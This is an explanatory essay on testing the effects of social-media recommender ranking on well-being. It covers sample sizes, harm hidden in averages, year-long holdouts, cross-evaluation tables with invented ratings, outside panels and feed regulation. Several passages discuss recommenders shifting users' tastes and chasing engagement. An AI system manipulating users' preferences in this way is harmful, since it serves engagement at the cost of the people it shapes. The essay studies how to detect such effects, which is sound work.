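Surveying the same people before and after an experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's starting point. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, a test needs only 36 percent as many people, or about 2,300 per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues surveyed people beforehand but could barely detect their small effect on hostility between parties, so their finding of no effect on well-being doesn't rule out an effect of similar size.

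Narrower questions can also make an effect visible. An internal Instagram study found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but had no effect on general well-being. A platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had likewise reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to raise general well-being. YouTube has asked people which problems they noticed on their homepage that day, such as too much clickbait or too few new topics. Answers like these are easier to connect to a ranking change than answers about life as a whole. But they can improve without any gain in well-being, so they complement the broad measures and can't replace them.

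### Harm hidden in an average

An average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If a change improves the well-being of 90 percent of users by 0.02 standard deviations and worsens that of the other 10 percent by 0.18, the average effect is zero.

The harm in this example would be easier to detect than most average effects if researchers knew which users to examine. By the same formula, detecting an effect of 0.18 requires about 500 people per group. One user in ten is affected, so a random sample of 5,000 users per group would include enough of them. That is fewer than the 6,400 per group needed to detect an average effect of 0.05.

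The difficulty is identifying the vulnerable group in advance. Researchers who compare 20 groups after the fact should expect about one to show a significant difference by chance. They therefore need to name a few groups before the test, based on a reason to expect harm, and confirm any surprising result in a second test.

Some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people often respond very differently to the same change depending on their country, age or how much they use the product. Others thought that most changes affect everyone in roughly the same proportion. Even a proportional change may help or harm some people much more than others. If a ranking change increases everyone's exposure to misinformation by 10 percent, someone who normally sees 10 false posts a week will see one more, while someone who normally sees 100 will see 10 more.

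### Users whose standards have changed

All the checks so far accept people's ratings as they are. If a recommender has changed what people want, as in the story about Bob and the conspiracy videos, even following every user and getting an answer from each would give a misleading result.

A better test would have people judge recommendations from a system that hasn't been influencing them. Suppose a company keeps a random group on its old recommender for a year while everyone else gets a new one. It then asks people in both groups to rate videos chosen by each system, without saying which system chose each video. The invented ratings below show three possible results.

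| What happened | Old-system users rate old videos | Old-system users rate new videos | New-system users rate old videos | New-system users rate new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The videos got better | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Users became easier to please | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Users acquired a taste for the new videos | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

In an ordinary A/B test, people rate only the videos from their own system, so the result would be 3.6 against 4.0 in every row. The cross-evaluation distinguishes the three cases. To make it fair, the company should have each system choose videos for the person rating them, because a stranger's personalized feed might disappoint anyone.

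In the third row, each group prefers what it is used to. This proves that the recommender influenced its users' tastes, but it doesn't show whether the change was good for them. Further judgments can help, but each has a weakness.

A company can ask users to judge a sample of recommendations before they first use the new system. The system can't have influenced those judgments, but they are also less informed. The company can ask again after users have spent a few weeks away from the app, when their habits have had time to weaken. If they still value what they had been watching, their approval is better evidence that the system served them well than ratings they gave while using it every night. However, users who agree to take a break may differ from those who refuse.

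People who have never used the platform are free of both systems' influence, but they also differ from users because most of them chose not to join, and they may not know the subject or the style of video. YouTube's outside evaluators are only a partial substitute, because they apply the company's guidelines and don't say what they would want for themselves.

Researchers have run parts of these designs. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people valued Facebook again after a four-week break, but they were valuing the whole platform, not its recommendations. Milli and colleagues had people rate posts from two Twitter feeds without telling them which feed each post came from, but didn't first assign them to different feeds for months.

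Companies have run the long holdouts, but the published results of Facebook's clickbait holdout and Twitter's chronological one cover how much people used the platforms, not what either group thought of the other's feed. Yu and colleagues measured TikTok's long-run gain in retention by moving some users back to the old system after the launch (a reversal). Asking those users to rate the old system would also be a simple test for changed standards. If their ratings differ from those of people who never left it, the new system has probably changed how they judge recommendations.

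The published tests of survey-based ranking at Google, Kuaishou, Meta and TikTok don't report a cross-evaluation. Running one would take little extra work for a company that already has a holdout, because it would only need to show each group some videos chosen by the other system.

### Measurement from outside

Because a company has an interest in how these tests come out, independent researchers have looked for ways to run their own, such as surveying a panel of people recruited outside the platform. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California regularly asks such a panel about good and bad experiences on social media. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its results confirm several of Meta's internal findings, such as people's complaints about political content. Researchers can also keep surveying panel members after they delete an app, when a survey inside the app can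 no longer reach them.

Researchers can use panels to compare platforms, but not to assign people to different rankings. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to make those assignments without the companies' help. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve.

The researchers also had trouble keeping participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The first survey received 16,823 responses, but the last received only 3,739. The researchers found no significant differences between participants who dropped out and those who stayed, but they could compare only the characteristics they had measured, a limit that also applies to nonresponse inside an app.

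Northwestern University (2026) reports that Brady's team tested feeds on Bluesky, where outsiders can openly build their own, and found only modest effects on what people did. Brady concluded that ranking by engagement changes what people see more reliably than how they act, at least over two months. A test that recorded only clicks and visits would therefore have missed most of what the feeds changed.

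Researchers can also build their own service. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a platform funded by the US National Science Foundation. Since January 2025 it has emailed consenting research subjects a personalized daily selection of Associated Press articles. Academics can test their own recommenders on these subscribers and survey them.

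New POPROX subscribers rate their interest in each of 14 topics and can revise their answers later. If researchers keep the original answers, they have a record of what people wanted before the recommender could influence them, which they need to test for changed standards. However, POPROX's builders face some of the same pressure to retain subscribers as a company does. They had too little data to train a recommender on their own readers, so they started with one trained on another news dataset, using only headlines. Unlike a feed, a daily email has a natural end, so it may be a poor place to study compulsive use.

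Under the EU's Digital Services Act, outside researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks such as harm to mental well-being. They might obtain survey answers or the results of past experiments. But if a company never asked its holdout group to rate the new system's videos, it has no such ratings to share, and researchers can't use their right to request data to make it run the experiment.

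The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants to make companies produce that evidence. Its *Better Feeds* proposals would require them to run year-long holdouts, publish the combined results and submit the experiments to an independent auditor. Companies would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value, and to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results. They would have to offer at least one feed that supports long-term value, and minors would get such a feed by default. If a company didn't know enough about what benefits minors, it would have to give them a non-personalized feed. The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) presents these proposals to European policymakers, and argues that designs built for engagement can contribute to illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and overuse by minors.

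A free-market objection is that such rules give governments power over what people see. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* argues that many attempts to regulate feeds endanger the free internet and raise serious First Amendment concerns. This objection is stronger against requiring feeds to serve "long-term value" than against requiring companies to publish the results of experiments. A regulator enforcing long-term value would have to decide what counts as valuable, whereas a company compelled to publish could still rank content as it likes.

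Holdouts also have practical drawbacks. A large platform makes many changes in a year, and a holdout measures their combined effect, so a bad result wouldn't show which change to undo. Engineers would have to maintain old versions of the software, and the people in the holdout would go without improvements, possibly including protections against harmful content. A company could give the holdout group urgent safety fixes, but each one would make the two groups more alike and the comparison less informative.

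The proposals also let companies choose their own measures of long-term value. A company could run a sound 12-month experiment, have it audited and publish the results, yet report only that users kept coming back. To prevent this, regulators could require a few common measures, such as regret, the share of users who quit and the response rate in each group, while leaving the ranking itself to the company.
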